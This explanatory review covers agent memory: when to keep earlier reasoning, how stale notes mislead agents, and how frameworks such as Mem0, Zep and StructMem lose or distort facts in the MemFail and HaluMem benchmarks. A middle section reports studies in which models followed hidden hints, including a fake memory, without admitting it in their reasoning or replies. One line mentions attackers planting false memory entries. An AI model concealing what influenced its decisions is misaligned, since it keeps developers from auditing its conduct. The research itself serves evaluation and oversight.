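An agent that reasons before every action soon has a long record of its reasoning. Its developer can leave that record in the prompt for the agent to reread, or delete it to save space in the context window and have the agent work things out again. Keeping the record may save effort, but a conclusion that was right five steps ago may be wrong by now.

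In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), Mouseli and Moayedi separately measured the benefits of writing new reasoning and of keeping old reasoning. The old reasoning stays in the context window, so the agent doesn't have to search for it, and the experiments test only how the model uses text it already has.

### The file-locking task

The agent manages three log files and report.txt. Each file is in one of two folders, /logs or /archive, and is either locked or unlocked. The agent has to move every unlocked log file from /logs to /archive, never touch a locked file, and leave report.txt locked at the end. It issues one command per turn, for at most eight turns. The stat command shows whether a file is locked, but it uses a turn.

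The first message lists whether each file is locked. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles the lock on a random file. The agent learns which file the job toggled, but not whether that file is now locked. It can always work this out, because every earlier message and command stays in the prompt. The file's last stated value still holds if the number of toggles since then is even, and is reversed if the number is odd.

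Mouseli and Moayedi print one complete episode, in which Qwen3-8B acts without reasoning. At the start, alpha.log is unlocked and the other three files are locked.

| Turn | Command | What the agent sees | State of the file concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to /logs | Now in /logs | |
| 2 | List the files | beta.log, gamma.log; toggle on gamma.log | gamma.log: locked → unlocked |
| 3 | stat gamma.log | Unlocked | |
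| 4 | Move gamma.log | Moved; toggle on beta.log | beta.log: locked → unlocked |
| 5 | stat beta.log | Unlocked | |
| 6 | Move beta.log | Moved; toggle on beta.log | beta.log: unlocked → locked |
| 7 | stat beta.log | Locked | |
| 8 | Finish | | |

The agent succeeds because alpha.log was already in the archive and report.txt stayed locked. But it uses three of its eight turns on checks it could have avoided by counting toggles. At turn 3, for example, gamma.log had started locked and been toggled once, so it had to be unlocked.

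Suppose the agent had written "beta.log is unlocked" after its check at turn 5, then used turn 6 for something else. The next toggle would have made this note false while beta.log was still in /logs. An agent that trusted the note would move a locked file, unless it reread the history, counted two toggles and left the file alone.

### Writing new reasoning and keeping old reasoning

Mouseli and Moayedi tested two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason or answer directly with the same weights. They varied whether the agent reasoned before each command and how much of its earlier replies stayed in the prompt. Their main measure was the violation rate:

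violation rate = attempts to move or delete a locked file / all attempts to move or delete a file in /logs

| Condition | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8% | 15.2% | 28.5% |
| New reasoning, only earlier commands kept | 1.9% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| New reasoning, short earlier notes also kept | 2.3% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| New reasoning, all earlier reasoning kept | 1.4% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

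In the ordinary eight-turn episodes, writing new reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 22.8% to 1.9%. Keeping the earlier reasoning as well lowered it to 1.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Writing also had the larger effect in Qwen3.5-9B, lowering the rate by 10.4 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points from keeping earlier reasoning. Writing helped at all five sizes of Qwen3 the researchers tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

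Qwen3-8B completed the whole task in 74 to 76% of episodes with reasoning and 44% without, so the agents that reasoned didn't avoid violations by doing less. The agent without reasoning checked locks more often, about three times per episode, compared with 1.5 to 1.7 for the agents that reasoned.

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B tried to move a locked log file 112 times. In 106 of those cases, the prompt gave the file's last value as "locked" and no job had toggled it since, so most of the mistakes did not come from missing a toggle. New reasoning therefore seems to help the model both work out the current state and apply the rule to it.

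### When earlier reasoning is worth keeping

Keeping the earlier reasoning helped more in longer episodes. With sixteen turns and seven toggles, it reduced Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%, even though the model also reasoned afresh at each step. The short notes alone made no difference in these episodes.

Notes of earlier reasoning also helped an agent that could not reason at the current step. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 decisions from saved runs of each model and had the model choose the next command without reasoning first. Keeping the earlier reasoning cut violations from 5.25 to 1.25 per 100 decisions for Qwen3-8B and from 9.75 to 1.25 for Qwen3.5-9B. Part of this drop came from inaction, since Qwen3.5-9B safely moved log files only 24 times with the earlier reasoning, compared with 67 times when it reasoned afresh without it.

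These results come from tests of two small models from one developer on one artificial task, in which the full history of events is always visible. Many real agents summarise or drop early messages, so an old note may be the only record of what happened. Mouseli and Moayedi did not test that case.

Other studies suggest that the value of old reasoning depends heavily on the model. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, deleted the reasoning from earlier turns while eight open models worked through conversations that required software tools. The models' actions and the results stayed in the prompt. The effect on success ranged from a gain of 3.9 percentage points to a loss of 51.3. Size didn't explain the difference, since the effect varied by 51.5 points among models with about 32 billion parameters.

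The benefit of keeping earlier reasoning can vary by task, even for the same model. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that it improved Qwen3-8B by roughly 3 to 5% on multi-turn tool use, the same kind of test that Li and colleagues used. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) reports that in open-ended dialogue, keeping earlier reasoning lowered Qwen3.8-Flash's average score on three of four tasks and raised it on the fourth.

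A developer may not know which of these conditions an agent is running under, because model providers handle old reasoning differently. According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI recommends passing it on to later turns, Anthropic's servers remove it from older turns, and DeepSeek advises discarding it. When a routing service switches a conversation between providers, the old reasoning is usually lost. Li and colleagues suggest testing each new model version on the intended tasks both with and without the old reasoning.

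An agent may not need to use the same policy at every step. In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) took successful runs by Qwen3.5-9B on simulated science tasks and online shopping. They kept the reasoning up to a certain turn, deleted the rest, and had the model choose the later actions again. Some reasoning supported only the next action, while other reasoning, such as a plan, supported several.

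Cheng and colleagues then trained an agent to skip reasoning it didn't need. For each piece of reasoning in a successful run, they measured how much less likely the original actions became without it. If the drop was small for the current action and every later one, they treated the reasoning as unnecessary. On four benchmarks, the resulting agent wrote 32 to 80% fewer reasoning tokens than an agent trained the ordinary way, and succeeded about as often. It still had to reason when the situation changed in a way its earlier reasoning didn't cover, which can happen every second turn in the file-locking task.

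### When a note becomes false

Mouseli and Moayedi tested what happens when a note becomes outdated. For each model, they selected 75 points at which an earlier note correctly described a log file as unlocked, then continued each history in two ways. In one, nothing happened to the file, so moving it was safe. In the other, the latest message announced that the lock had been toggled, so the file was now locked and the note was false. The table shows how many times out of 75 the agent moved the file in each case.

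| Condition | Qwen3-8B, no toggle (safe) | Qwen3-8B, toggle (unsafe) | Qwen3.5-9B, no toggle (safe) | Qwen3.5-9B, toggle (unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, note removed | 10 | 10 | 32 | 20 |
| No reasoning, note kept | 36 | 31 | 33 | 17 |
| New reasoning, note removed | 36 | 19 | 46 | 13 |
| New reasoning, note kept | 52 | 21 | 40 | 1 |

Without new reasoning, keeping the note after the toggle had made it false raised Qwen3-8B's unsafe moves from 10 to 31. The model moved the file almost as often as when the note was still true (31 compared with 36), so the toggle had little effect on its behavior. Keeping the false note did not have this effect on Qwen3.5-9B, which made 20 unsafe moves without the note and 17 with it.

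The count of unsafe moves can mislead if read alone. Qwen3-8B made the fewest, 10, when it had no note and no reasoning, but it also moved the file only 10 times when moving was safe. It didn't respond to the toggle at all. A better measure is how much the agent's behaviour changes when the event occurs:

update sensitivity = share of cases moved when moving is safe − share moved when it is unsafe

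For Qwen3-8B with the note, the sensitivity is (36 − 31) / 75 ≈ 0.07 without new reasoning and (52 − 21) / 75 ≈ 0.41 with it. Mouseli and Moayedi also tested the reverse situation, where the note read "locked" and a toggle unlocked the file. Across both situations, new reasoning raised the sensitivity from 0.07 to 0.33 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.11 to 0.31 for Qwen3.5-9B. The improvement was about as large when they removed the notes, so new reasoning helps the agent respond to events in general, not only correct its own notes.

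Qwen3-8B still moved the newly locked file in 21 of 75 cases after reasoning afresh. In all 21, the background job had toggled the same file at least once before, as with beta.log in the episode above. In 11 of them, Qwen3-8B wrote that the job had toggled the file "again" but concluded that the file was unlocked.

This pattern suggested that the model was confusing two similar events. Mouseli and Moayedi therefore added each event's position to its announcement, such as "Event after command 4", and told the model that each line described a separate event. The labels didn't reveal any lock values. In a new run of both versions, the labels cut Qwen3-8B's unsafe moves from 26 to 13 of 75 and raised its correct moves after an unlocking toggle from 16 to 26. They had no clear effect without reasoning, and little effect on Qwen3.5-9B, which rarely made this mistake. This result is a reason for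 memory stores to record when each event happened and keep repeated events as separate entries, though nobody has tested the labels there.

### What the reasoning contributes

New reasoning gives the model extra tokens, relevant text and a statement of the current locks, and any of these might explain the benefit. To test them separately, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved prompts per model and placed different texts before the command. The prompts come from later turns, so these violation rates cannot be compared with those of the full episodes.

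| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B: violations / attempts | Qwen3.5-9B: violations / attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 / 43 (49%) | 21 / 52 (40%) |
| Dots, as many as the reasoning has tokens | 27 / 58 (47%) | 21 / 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from another episode | 23 / 28 (82%) | 10 / 25 (40%) |
| Accurate table of locks and locations | 32 / 101 (32%) | 20 / 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 / 52 (6%) | 2 / 46 (4%) |

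The dots made almost no difference, which agrees with the simpler test by Wei and colleagues. Reasoning from another episode did not lower the rate for either model. It was fluent and on the right subject, but it described the wrong files as locked.

The result with the accurate table is the most relevant to memory. The table gave the model every fact it needed immediately before the command, yet the model often moved a file that the table listed as locked. With the table, Qwen3-8B committed fewer violations per attempt, but it issued 148 move commands instead of 79 and checked a lock 18 times instead of 155, so its total violations rose from 21 to 32. A memory framework that always retrieves the correct, current entry could fail in the same way if the model acts without reasoning about that entry.

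The researchers also swapped reasoning between two versions of the same history. The versions differed only in whether one log file started out locked, and no later step changed that. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. When given the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, almost as often as it moved the file when it was unlocked (45). Qwen3.5-9B, also given the swapped reasoning, moved the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs. In these cases the models followed the reasoning even though the history contained the correct value.

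The models seem to have followed the plan in the swapped text more than its individual statements. When Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the words "locked" and "unlocked" in the model's statements about the file, its decision whether to move the file changed in just one pair. In pairs where a toggle had changed the lock, swapping the text still redirected Qwen3-8B but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B.

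### Whether the reasoning shows which memory the agent used

In the swap experiments, changing an agent's reasoning changed its action. This is some evidence that developers can read the reasoning to find out which memory led to a decision. But the experiments don't show that the reasoning mentions everything that influenced the action. A retrieved entry can influence a model's conclusion without appearing in the reasoning that precedes it.

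Several experiments have found such omissions by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises two of them. Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that a suggested answer in the prompt could change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

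Young extended the test to 12 open models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted only the cases in which the model switched to that answer, then had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' figure. This is probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement.

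One of the hints imitated a memory, with a statement that the model had chosen a particular answer to the same question in a previous conversation. Models acknowledged this hint in only 35.5% of the cases where it changed their answer, compared with 79.4% for a hint presented as coming from a stolen answer key. This is the closest evidence on whether models disclose their use of memory, but the 35.5% figure is uncertain because a second method, which combined keywords with three other judges, gave 68.6%.

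Models mention hints even less often in their final replies than in their reasoning. For *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and replies from the same set of experiments for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed a hint, such words appeared in its reasoning but not in its reply, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. Users often see only the reply, or at most a summary of the reasoning.

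Asking an agent what it remembers is not a reliable check. When Mouseli and Moayedi had Qwen3-8B state whether a file was locked, without reasoning first, its answers were nearly perfect if the last written value was still current. If an odd number of toggles had made that value outdated, the model tended to give the outdated value. It also moved files plainly marked "locked" 106 times, so even a correct answer was a poor guide to what it would do.

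The more reliable way to find out whether an agent used a memory is to change the memory and see whether the action changes. Suppose an assistant has stored that a user cycles to work only in dry weather, and it recommends the train on a rainy day. The developer can run the same request 20 times with the entry and 20 times without it. If the assistant recommends the train in 19 runs with the entry and seven without, the entry raises the chance of that recommendation by 60 percentage points. One run of each would not be enough, because the action can change even when the memory doesn't. Mouseli and Moayedi repeated identical decisions with reasoning, and the model chose a different command in 22 to 36% of them, even with settings that should have removed randomness.

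The test result also depends on whether the developer deletes the entry or changes its content. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did both with a web agent's stored lessons in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*. Deleting the lessons made the agent less successful, but replacing them with irrelevant text or meaningless symbols made little difference. The agent apparently benefited more from having text in that position than from what the text said. A developer who only deleted the lessons would have concluded that their content was helping.

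### Retrieving reasoning about other problems

A method for solving an equation stays correct, unlike a note about the state of a lock that can be toggled, so reasoning about one problem might be worth storing for use on similar ones. Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, built a store from the reasoning that Gemini-2-thinking had written for about 59,000 problems, mostly in mathematics. For each new question, an embedding search found the three closest entries, and a different model received them as examples before answering.

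They tested the store on the 60 problems of the 2025 and 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition. They removed any stored text that closely matched a test question.

| What the model received | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.7% | 78.3% | 53.3% |
| Complete reasoning | 86.7% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Passages of 512 tokens | 91.7% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Reasoning rewritten as short steps | 91.7% | 81.7% | 73.3% |
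| Reasoning rewritten as mistakes to avoid | 93.3% | 81.7% | 76.7% |
| Reasoning condensed to its main ideas | 88.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

The shorter forms helped all three models, while the complete reasoning helped only one. With 60 problems, a five-point difference is only three problems, so the ranking of the shorter forms is uncertain. Gemini-2.5-Flash's large gain may also have come from the examples helping it finish in time. On one problem that Arabzadeh and colleagues describe, all eight of its attempts without retrieval broke off before reaching an answer. Gains on science questions and programming were smaller, at most about four points for the other two models.

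Retrieving similar problems doesn't by itself explain the improvement. When the store held only Gemini-2-thinking's final solutions, without the reasoning that led to them, GPT-5 scored 81.7% on the AIME problems, below its score with no retrieval. Searches of Wikipedia, code and other general collections helped in some cases and hurt in others. But on programming, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored higher with final solutions (56.4%) than with reasoning (48.0%).

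These gains don't necessarily contradict the file-locking experiment, where reasoning from another episode didn't help, because the two studies used the borrowed text differently. Mouseli and Moayedi inserted it as the model's own finished reasoning, immediately before the command, so the model had no chance to adapt it. Arabzadeh and colleagues offered it as an example, so it added to the model's fresh reasoning about the new problem rather than replacing it.

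The form of the stored text matters most for weaker models. On MATH, an easier set of problems, passages of unedited reasoning raised the scores of two small models by one or two points and lowered the scores of two others by about as much. Reasoning rewritten as short steps raised all four models' scores, by 6.8 to 13.6 points. An inexpensive model did the rewriting once in advance, and all three rewritten versions of the 59,000 entries cost about $65 to produce.

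## Choosing a memory framework, and what is lost in storing and finding

The developer of a memory framework has to decide whether a model rewrites text before storing it. That decision affects both what information is lost and how easily the agent can find what remains. Stored reasoning about mathematics became more useful when a model shortened it, but facts about a user or a project are riskier to shorten, because one missing word can reverse what the agent should do.

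### Keeping the text or extracting facts

The simplest design stores text exactly as it arrived, dividing conversations into pieces and finding them by embedding search. Storage doesn't involve a language model, so it takes little compute and loses no text. But when a piece covers several subjects, its embedding is a weaker match for any one of them, and the reader has to get through more irrelevant text.

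Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe a framework that stores short facts instead. After each exchange between user and assistant, it takes three steps:

1. A model reads the new messages, the ten messages before them and a running summary of the conversation, and writes out the facts worth keeping.
2. For each fact, the software finds the ten most similar entries in the store.
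3. The model compares the fact with those entries and chooses to add it, update an entry with it, delete an entry that it contradicts, or do nothing.

This design dates from April 2025, and the company behind Mem0 may have changed the product since. Mem0's developers claim that it uses over 90% fewer tokens than giving the model the whole conversation. The saving depends on a model correctly choosing which facts to extract and what to do with each one. A mistake in either choice is hard to undo because the stored entry doesn't include the original wording.

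*SimpleMem* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) has a model rewrite the conversation more thoroughly. The model skips small talk, replaces pronouns with names and phrases such as "next Friday" with dates, and merges related facts. In one example, "User wants coffee", "User prefers oat milk" and "User likes it hot" become "User prefers hot coffee with oat milk". Liu and colleagues call their compression lossless, but this merge turns a wish for coffee, perhaps on one occasion, into a lasting preference. At retrieval, a model plans the search and decides how many entries it needs, from three to 20. The software then combines the results of keyword, embedding and date searches.

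### Links, events and graphs

A framework can also keep the original text and add to it. In *A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), each note holds the text, its time, and keywords, tags and a description that a model writes. The framework finds the most similar older notes, and the model decides which of them to link to the new one. The model may also rewrite the older notes' descriptions, keywords and tags. According to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the released code makes two model calls to store each note, while reading uses only similarity search and links. The added text gives a search more to match but makes each note longer.

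*StructMem* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) organises memory around events. For each message, a model writes entries about what happened and about how people and events affected one another, all marked with the message's time stamp. Periodically, the framework gathers recent entries and similar older ones, adds everything else recorded at the same moments, and has a model write a further entry about the connections. The original entries stay in the store, but StructMem has no mechanism for revising them when the facts change.

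Zep stores a knowledge graph, a network in which nodes represent people, places and things, and labelled connections represent facts about them. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes three layers. The lowest holds the original messages. The middle layer holds entities and facts, which a model extracts from each message using the previous four as context. The top layer groups closely connected entities and summarises each group. Every fact carries dates for when it was true, so when someone's address changes, Zep can give the old address an end date instead of deleting it. Zep searches the graph by matching keywords, comparing embeddings and following connections.

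*The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts external memory into free text, graphs and vectors. Many frameworks mix these forms, and Zep uses all three.

### Memory that the agent manages itself

In the designs above, software writes to the store whenever new messages arrive. In MemGPT, the agent does more of this work itself, calling functions to move text between its context window and the external store. Its developers now maintain MemGPT under the name Letta. The agent can edit a short block of text that always stays in the window, and it can search the store for older material. It can use the facts in the block without a search, but space is limited, so it has to judge which facts to keep there.

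Many coding agents keep notes in plain text files. In a later session, the agent lists the folder, opens a file or searches for a word. A person can read and correct the notes with an ordinary editor. Word search works well for exact names, such as function names, but misses notes that use a different word for the same thing.

LangGraph, a library from the company LangChain, is orchestration software, which runs the agent's steps in order and passes information between them. It can save the state of a run after each step, so that the agent can resume after an interruption, and it offers a store that lasts across conversations. The developer has to decide what to write to that store, but LangMem, from the same company, can take over that task. *GASim* (2026) describes LangMem as extracting and consolidating knowledge from conversations, with a manager that updates the agent's memory in the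 background.

The large model providers also build memory into their products. In 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT could save short facts about a user and draw on past chats. Anthropic offered developers a tool that let its Claude models create, read and edit files in a folder that the developer's software controlled. Providers often revise these features. Before relying on one, a developer should find out whether it can list everything it has stored, because without that list nobody can check what it lost.

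### One condition in three designs

MemFail, a benchmark by Garg and colleagues, contains a short essay about Sylas, a character described as a shrewd negotiator. The essay includes the sentence "Sylas draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation". Later, someone reports that Sylas has been meditating, not negotiating, and asks whether he would draw a map now. The answer is no, but an agent can only know this if the condition reaches the model that answers the question.

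A verbatim store keeps the whole essay as one entry. If the search returns it, the reader sees the condition. In a large store, though, the essay's other subjects may weaken its match with a question about maps, and shorter entries about drawing may rank above it.

Mem0 would turn the essay into several facts. If one is "Sylas draws maps only after a negotiation", the design works well because this short entry closely matches the question. But the model might instead write "Sylas is a shrewd negotiator" and "Sylas draws elaborate maps". Both sound reasonable, but together they suggest that the answer is yes.

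Zep would keep the essay in its lowest layer and store a fact connecting "Sylas" to "elaborate maps". A connection between two entities doesn't naturally include a condition, so the model would have to add it to the sentence describing the fact. If the model leaves it out, the original message still contains it, but the search that Rasmussen and colleagues describe returns facts and summaries. The reader would therefore miss the condition unless the agent followed the link back to the message.

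### How MemFail assigns an error to a stage

To measure such losses, Garg and colleagues built five datasets and ran Mem0, A-MEM, SimpleMem and StructMem on each.

| Dataset | What the system receives | What the question requires | Graded questions | Most common error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional-Facts (Easy) | A short essay with a rule in one sentence | Applying the rule to a new case | 100 | Summarising |
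| Conditional-Facts (Hard) | An essay with the rule spread over three separate sentences | Applying the rule to a new case | 100 | Summarising |
| Coexisting-Facts | Two to five preferences, each in its own conversation | Naming all of them | 100 | Retrieval |
| Persona-Retrieval | A longer essay about one person | Recalling a detail, or admitting to knowing nothing about someone else | 300 | Summarising (storing, in Mem0) |
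| Long-Hop | A chain of two to four facts, each in its own conversation | Following the chain to its end | 92 | Retrieval |

After each question, a judge model receives the correct answer, every entry in the store and the entries that the search returned. For each piece of information the question needed, it makes four checks in order and stops at the first failure:

1. If the store contains no trace of the information, it records a storage error.
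2. If a trace exists but an essential detail is missing, it records a summary error.
3. If the entry is accurate but the search didn't return it, it records a retrieval error.
4. If the reader had the entry and still answered wrongly, it records a reasoning error.

The storage check is lenient enough to pass a paraphrase attached to the wrong person. Most open-source frameworks summarise and store in a single operation, so an observer sees only the result. If a framework garbles a fact and then stores nothing, the judge has to count the failure as a storage error.

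GPT-5-mini was both the reader and the judge. In a check of 364 classifications, the judge agreed with human labels on 358. The six disagreements were about whether an error arose in storing or summarising, or whether it arose in summarising or retrieval. None of the 364 was a reasoning error, so the check provides little evidence of how well the judge recognises those.

### What MemFail found

No system did best on every dataset. StructMem did well on most but very badly on Coexisting-Facts, and Mem0 showed the opposite pattern. Mem0 stored single sentences accurately, but with longer essays its model made too few calls to save all the details. The other three systems almost always stored some trace of the information, and most of their errors came from summarising or retrieving it.

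All four systems lost conditions when the rule was spread across an essay. In one example, a character called Thorne builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The search returned one entry about Thorne building them and another about a motivation chart on his workshop wall, but neither mentioned the threshold. The reader should have given a plain no when asked whether Thorne would start one at 5 out of 10, but it answered "Probably not a full new build right now" and suggested that he might tinker instead.

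The Hard dataset may overstate such losses. The instructions for generating its essays forbade phrases such as "only when" so that the system would have to combine separate clues. One essay therefore says that Gideon paints sailboats in teacups "usually" when he feels wistful, while the answer key treats the mood as a strict trigger. A framework could store "usually" accurately and lead the reader to answer "probably", which the benchmark counts as wrong. The result for A-MEM is also surprising, because A-MEM's published design keeps the original text in every note.

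In Long-Hop, the trouble was finding the later facts in a chain. One store held the facts that Carlos loves rainy afternoons, that they prompt him to bake banana bread, and that banana bread makes him post cheerful photos. For a question about what Carlos ends up doing on rainy afternoons, the search returned the first fact and an unrelated one about someone else's scarves. MemFail searches only once per question, so it doesn't test whether an agent could follow the chain by searching repeatedly, as IRCoT does with Wikipedia.

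Retrieving more entries helped on Coexisting-Facts, where extra entries are more likely to include the missing preferences. It made little difference when the framework had already dropped the detail. On questions about an unknown person, more entries sometimes made the answers worse, because the reader model's answers stated that it had no memory of that person but then used someone else's habits.

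Using a stronger model inside the framework generally didn't help either, and sometimes lowered accuracy. Garg and colleagues suggest that stronger reasoning models write longer entries that crowd the reader's context. Longer entries helped with conditions and personal details, but on Coexisting-Facts they made the right entries harder to find.

The baseline stored each conversation verbatim as one entry, which ruled out storage and summary errors. It did best on Conditional-Facts and worst on Long-Hop and Coexisting-Facts, where it had no way to connect facts from separate conversations. It often beat at least one of the four frameworks but almost never all of them. Reading its entries also took among the most tokens, about as many as reading A-MEM's. The gap could widen in real use, since MemFail's texts average fewer than 300 tokens and an ordinary conversation can be much longer.

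The explanations for these results are less certain than the results. Garg and colleagues describe StructMem as a knowledge graph and conclude that graphs help with causal chains but hurt general recall. But Xu, Chen and colleagues, who built StructMem, explicitly avoid an entity graph and store dated sentences instead. Garg and colleagues also list SimpleMem as storing text verbatim, although SimpleMem's developers describe heavy rewriting. MemFail therefore can't show whether graphs are better than flat lists of facts.

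Small differences between systems may also be noise. With 100 questions, a measured score of 50% is consistent with a true score between about 40% and 60%. Language models wrote all the essays and facts, so the range of topics and phrasing may be narrower than in real conversations.

### Errors in longer conversations

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, tested memory systems on much longer text. They simulated 20 users whose jobs, health, relationships and tastes change over the years, averaging about 160,000 tokens of conversation each. For every session, they listed the facts a system should store, almost 15,000 in all. In a second version, they added unrelated material, such as general questions and mathematics problems, until each user's history reached a million tokens.

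The assistant in these conversations sometimes makes a false statement about the user, which the user doesn't confirm. A good system should ignore it. In one example, the assistant said the user's friends Linda and Mark had been supportive. The user's reply mentioned Linda and Joseph, but the system stored Mark.

| System | Expected facts extracted | Extracted entries judged accurate | False statements ignored | Correct answers, 160,000 tokens | Correct answers, 1 million tokens |
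|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 53.0% | 28.1% |
| Mem0 with graph | 43.3% | 61.9% | 55.7% | 54.7% | 32.4% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 80.8% | 35.3% | 33.6% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 44.9% | 67.2% | 64.4% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 51.8% | 54.1% | 53.8% |
| Zep | not measured | not measured | not measured | 55.5% | 50.2% |

The first three columns of figures are for the shorter histories. Zep has no figures there because it offered no way to list what it had extracted from a given session.

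Every system with a measured result except MemOS missed more than half of the facts it should have extracted. The systems extracted important facts more often. When Chen and colleagues weighted the facts by importance, Mem0's score rose from 42.9% to 65.0%. Missing facts also caused most of the failed updates, since a system can't revise an entry it never made. Mem0 missed 74.0% of the required changes but made a wrong change in fewer than 1% of cases.

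MemOS extracted the most expected facts, partly because it wrote the most entries, 71,793 for fewer than 15,000 expected facts. It also ignored fewer than half of the assistant's false statements, and only 28.9% of them over the million-token histories. Memobase ignored most of the false statements but extracted only 14.6% of the expected facts, even though it wrote slightly more entries than Mem0. Systems that extracted more of the expected facts also tended to accept more false statements, so a builder needs to measure both.

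Unrelated material affected the systems very differently. Mem0's extraction rate fell from 42.9% to 3.2% in the longer histories, while the rates for MemOS and Supermemory rose. Some of the researchers work at MemTensor, which develops MemOS, so MemOS's lead needs independent confirmation. The comparison also didn't include a verbatim store, so it doesn't show whether any of these systems is better than plain search.

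HaluMem found far more missing facts than MemFail did. Text length probably explains part of the difference, since HaluMem sessions average about 8,300 tokens and MemFail essays have at most a few hundred. The tests also count stored facts differently. MemFail's judge accepts any trace of a fact, while HaluMem's extraction rate requires the fact itself.

Frameworks can also be poor at keeping what the assistant said, which matters when a user returns to ask about "the restaurant you recommended". Liu and colleagues, who developed a rival system, tested several frameworks on LongMemEval with GPT-4.1-mini. Mem0 correctly answered 87.1% of questions about a user's statements in one session but only 48.2% of those about the assistant's. LightMem's figures were 88.6% and 21.4%. GPT-4.1 correctly answered 96.4% of the questions about the assistant's statements when it read the whole history, so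 the information was there.

### Recording where an entry came from

When an agent stores a memory, nobody can know which details will matter later. *MemSIF* (2026) describes a passing remark about counselling that seemed too minor to store as a main fact. Answering a later question about education required that remark, and the system could answer because it had also kept a record of the original conversation. Without that record, it would have had to ask the user again.

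A link from each entry to its source makes this kind of recovery possible. It also lets a developer compare the entry with the original words, as MemFail's judge does for summary errors. For example, the system in *Structured Episodic Event Memory* (2026) uses the date of a conversation and a mention of three years to work out that something began in January 2019. The entry keeps a pointer to the text, so someone can check the calculation.

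An entry's source also includes who said it. HaluMem's false statements all came from the assistant, so a framework that records the speaker can at least treat an assistant's unconfirmed remark with more caution than a user's own statement. Attackers can also plant false entries, which is another reason to record each entry's source when it is stored.

Zep's *Context Graph overview*, in the product documentation, warns that a source link identifies the source data but doesn't guarantee that either the source or the fact derived from it is accurate. A link can also improve an answer only if the agent follows it. An agent could search short entries and then give the reader the passages behind them, which would combine easy retrieval with exact wording. There is little direct evidence for this combination, and Rasmussen and colleagues left Zep's links out of their experiments.

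### Choosing among the designs

Some projects may not need a framework. Xu, Chen and colleagues compared several systems on LOCOMO, a test whose conversations average about 26,000 tokens by Chhikara and colleagues' count. All the systems used GPT-4o-mini, and the table includes the cost of building the memory.

| Method | Score | Tokens to build the memory | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation in the context window | 73.8 | none | none |
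| LangMem | 58.1 | 11.1 million | 5,990 |
| A-MEM | 64.2 | 11.5 million | 11,754 |
| Mem0 | 66.9 | 12.2 million | 9,181 |
| Mem0 with graph | 68.4 | 35.8 million | 53,514 |
| Zep | 75.1 | not available | not available |
| StructMem | 76.8 | 1.9 million | 1,056 |

StructMem's lead is its own developers' claim, and vendors' scores for the same products often disagree. Giving the model the whole conversation beat four of the six frameworks, and that result is more credible because a memory framework's developers had no reason to favour it. When an agent's history fits comfortably in the context window, a builder should try this before paying for thousands of model calls. This approach becomes less attractive as the history grows, because the model has to reread all of it for every question.

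For ordinary conversation, it is doubtful that a graph is worth the extra tokens needed to build it. Xu, Chen and colleagues also built a flat list of facts and a graph to compare them directly. On the first LOCOMO conversation, the list took about 78,000 tokens to build and the graph about 402,000. Across the benchmark's four types of question, the graph scored up to 2.1 points higher than the list on three and 1.9 points lower on questions about time. A graph with dates is more clearly useful when people ask about the past, such as where a customer's office was last year, or when the agent has to combine conversations with business records.

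The evidence supports storing rules with exact conditions, such as medical restrictions, spending limits and permissions, in their original words. In MemFail, the verbatim store did best on this kind of material, and losing a condition can have serious consequences. A builder can limit the extra reading by storing only these rules verbatim.

Short extracted facts suit an assistant that has to collect many small preferences. Mem0 did well on MemFail's version of this task, and retrieving more entries helped. Extraction works poorly for long documents or sessions in which many details matter. MemFail and HaluMem both found that Mem0 left out much of the material in these cases.

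If questions depend on chains of events, StructMem's periodic summaries may help, but an agent that searches repeatedly might do as well with a simpler store. *On the Structural Memory of LLM Agents* (2024) compared several forms of memory and found that repeated retrieval worked best. It also found that passages and summaries suited long texts, while single facts and graph connections suited precise questions, and that a mixture gave the most balanced results.

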